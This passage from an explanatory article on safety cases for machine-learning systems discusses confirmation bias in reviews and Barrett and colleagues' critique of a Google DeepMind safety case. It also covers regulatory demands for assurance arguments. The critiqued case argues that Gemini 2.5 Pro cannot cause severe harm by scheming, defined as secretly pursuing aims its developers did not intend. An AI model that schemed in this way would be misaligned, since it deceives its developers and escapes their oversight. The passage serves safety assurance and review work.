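P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)

Evidence hardly matters if it is about as likely when the claim is false as when it is true. SMIRK's good results in the simulator are weak evidence about real roads because they would be quite likely whether or not the same network worked there. Barrett and colleagues found that thinking through such comparisons helped them understand the evidence, but the outputs weren't directly useful. They gave no numbers in their main text, partly because the probabilities were so subjective.

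### Looking for reasons to say yes

People who write a safety case usually want to finish it. They set out to show that the system is safe, so they are likely to notice supporting evidence and explain away the rest. This may have happened with the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson recommends that reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe. Barrett and colleagues followed this advice by writing counter-cases, which are full arguments, with their own evidence, that the original case doesn't justify deployment. They also recommend that reviewers form their own view of the hazards before reading the developer's analysis, so that they don't check only the hazards the developer thought of.

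This approach has its own bias, because a reviewer who sets out to find faults can always find some. Nobody can list every possible defeater, just as nobody can list everything that might appear on a street. The number of objections is therefore a poor measure of how unsafe a system is. The useful objections are those that would change the decision, and engineers on both sides have to argue about which objections would do so.

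A written safety case at least gives outside reviewers something specific to argue about. Without one, the assumption about pairs of conditions would still have shaped SMIRK's tests, but no outsider could have challenged it.

### A case without a defined system

Barrett and colleagues applied these methods to a Google DeepMind safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose AI model. In it, Google DeepMind argues that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They praised its clear structure and the company's decision to publish it.

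The reviewers couldn't tell exactly which system the safety case covered. The "AI model" might be the trained network alone, or it might include the software around it, such as long-term memory, tools and guardrails. A network that can only answer questions has far fewer ways to cause harm than one that can also run programs and keep information from earlier sessions, so test results for the first don't automatically apply to the second.

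The case was just as unclear about Gemini's surroundings. It covers "internal deployment" but doesn't detail which teams would use Gemini, for what work, or who would check the results. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the term included the rest of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Search and Gmail. A mistake in Android could have very different consequences from one in a small research project, so the reviewers couldn't judge how much evidence the case needed.

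For the braking car, this would be like claiming that "the car" is safe in "company use" without saying whether "the car" includes the radar or whether "company use" means driving on a test track or through a city. More tests of the network wouldn't answer either question.

There are three reasons for caution about the review. The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, which may have more detailed unpublished descriptions. They were also unsure whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only for research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. Bloomfield also helped to create the framework that the review used. None of this affects the finding about the published case, because any reader can check whether it defines the system and its surroundings. Barrett and colleagues see the gaps as typical of the field,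 not specific to Google DeepMind.

### What authorities ask for

Regulators increasingly expect companies to produce safety cases. California's April 2026 rules require them for autonomous vehicles, and the proposal behind the June 2026 global regulations did too.

Britain published draft safety principles for automated vehicles in June 2026. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The draft doesn't include explainability as a separate principle, which seems reasonable because many explanation methods perform poorly in experiments.

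The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning includes objectives for explainability. The agency also asks developers to define the conditions in which the ML component will operate and to show that their data cover those conditions. The same demand for a context model appears throughout AMLAS, and it should be easier to meet for a camera that looks at runways than for one that looks at city streets.

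ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification for road vehicles, calls for an assurance argument for the AI system. ISO can issue this kind of specification more quickly than a full international standard, and it isn't law unless a government makes it law. Paterson and colleagues list the draft of ISO/PAS 8800 among the guidance that AMLAS has supported.

Requiring a safety case doesn't ensure that anyone will look for its faults. The review of the Google DeepMind case took about four months of one person's working time, for a single round of comments on a published paper. A regulator would need far more time to review the complete evidence for a driverless fleet, and might have to start again when the company released new software.
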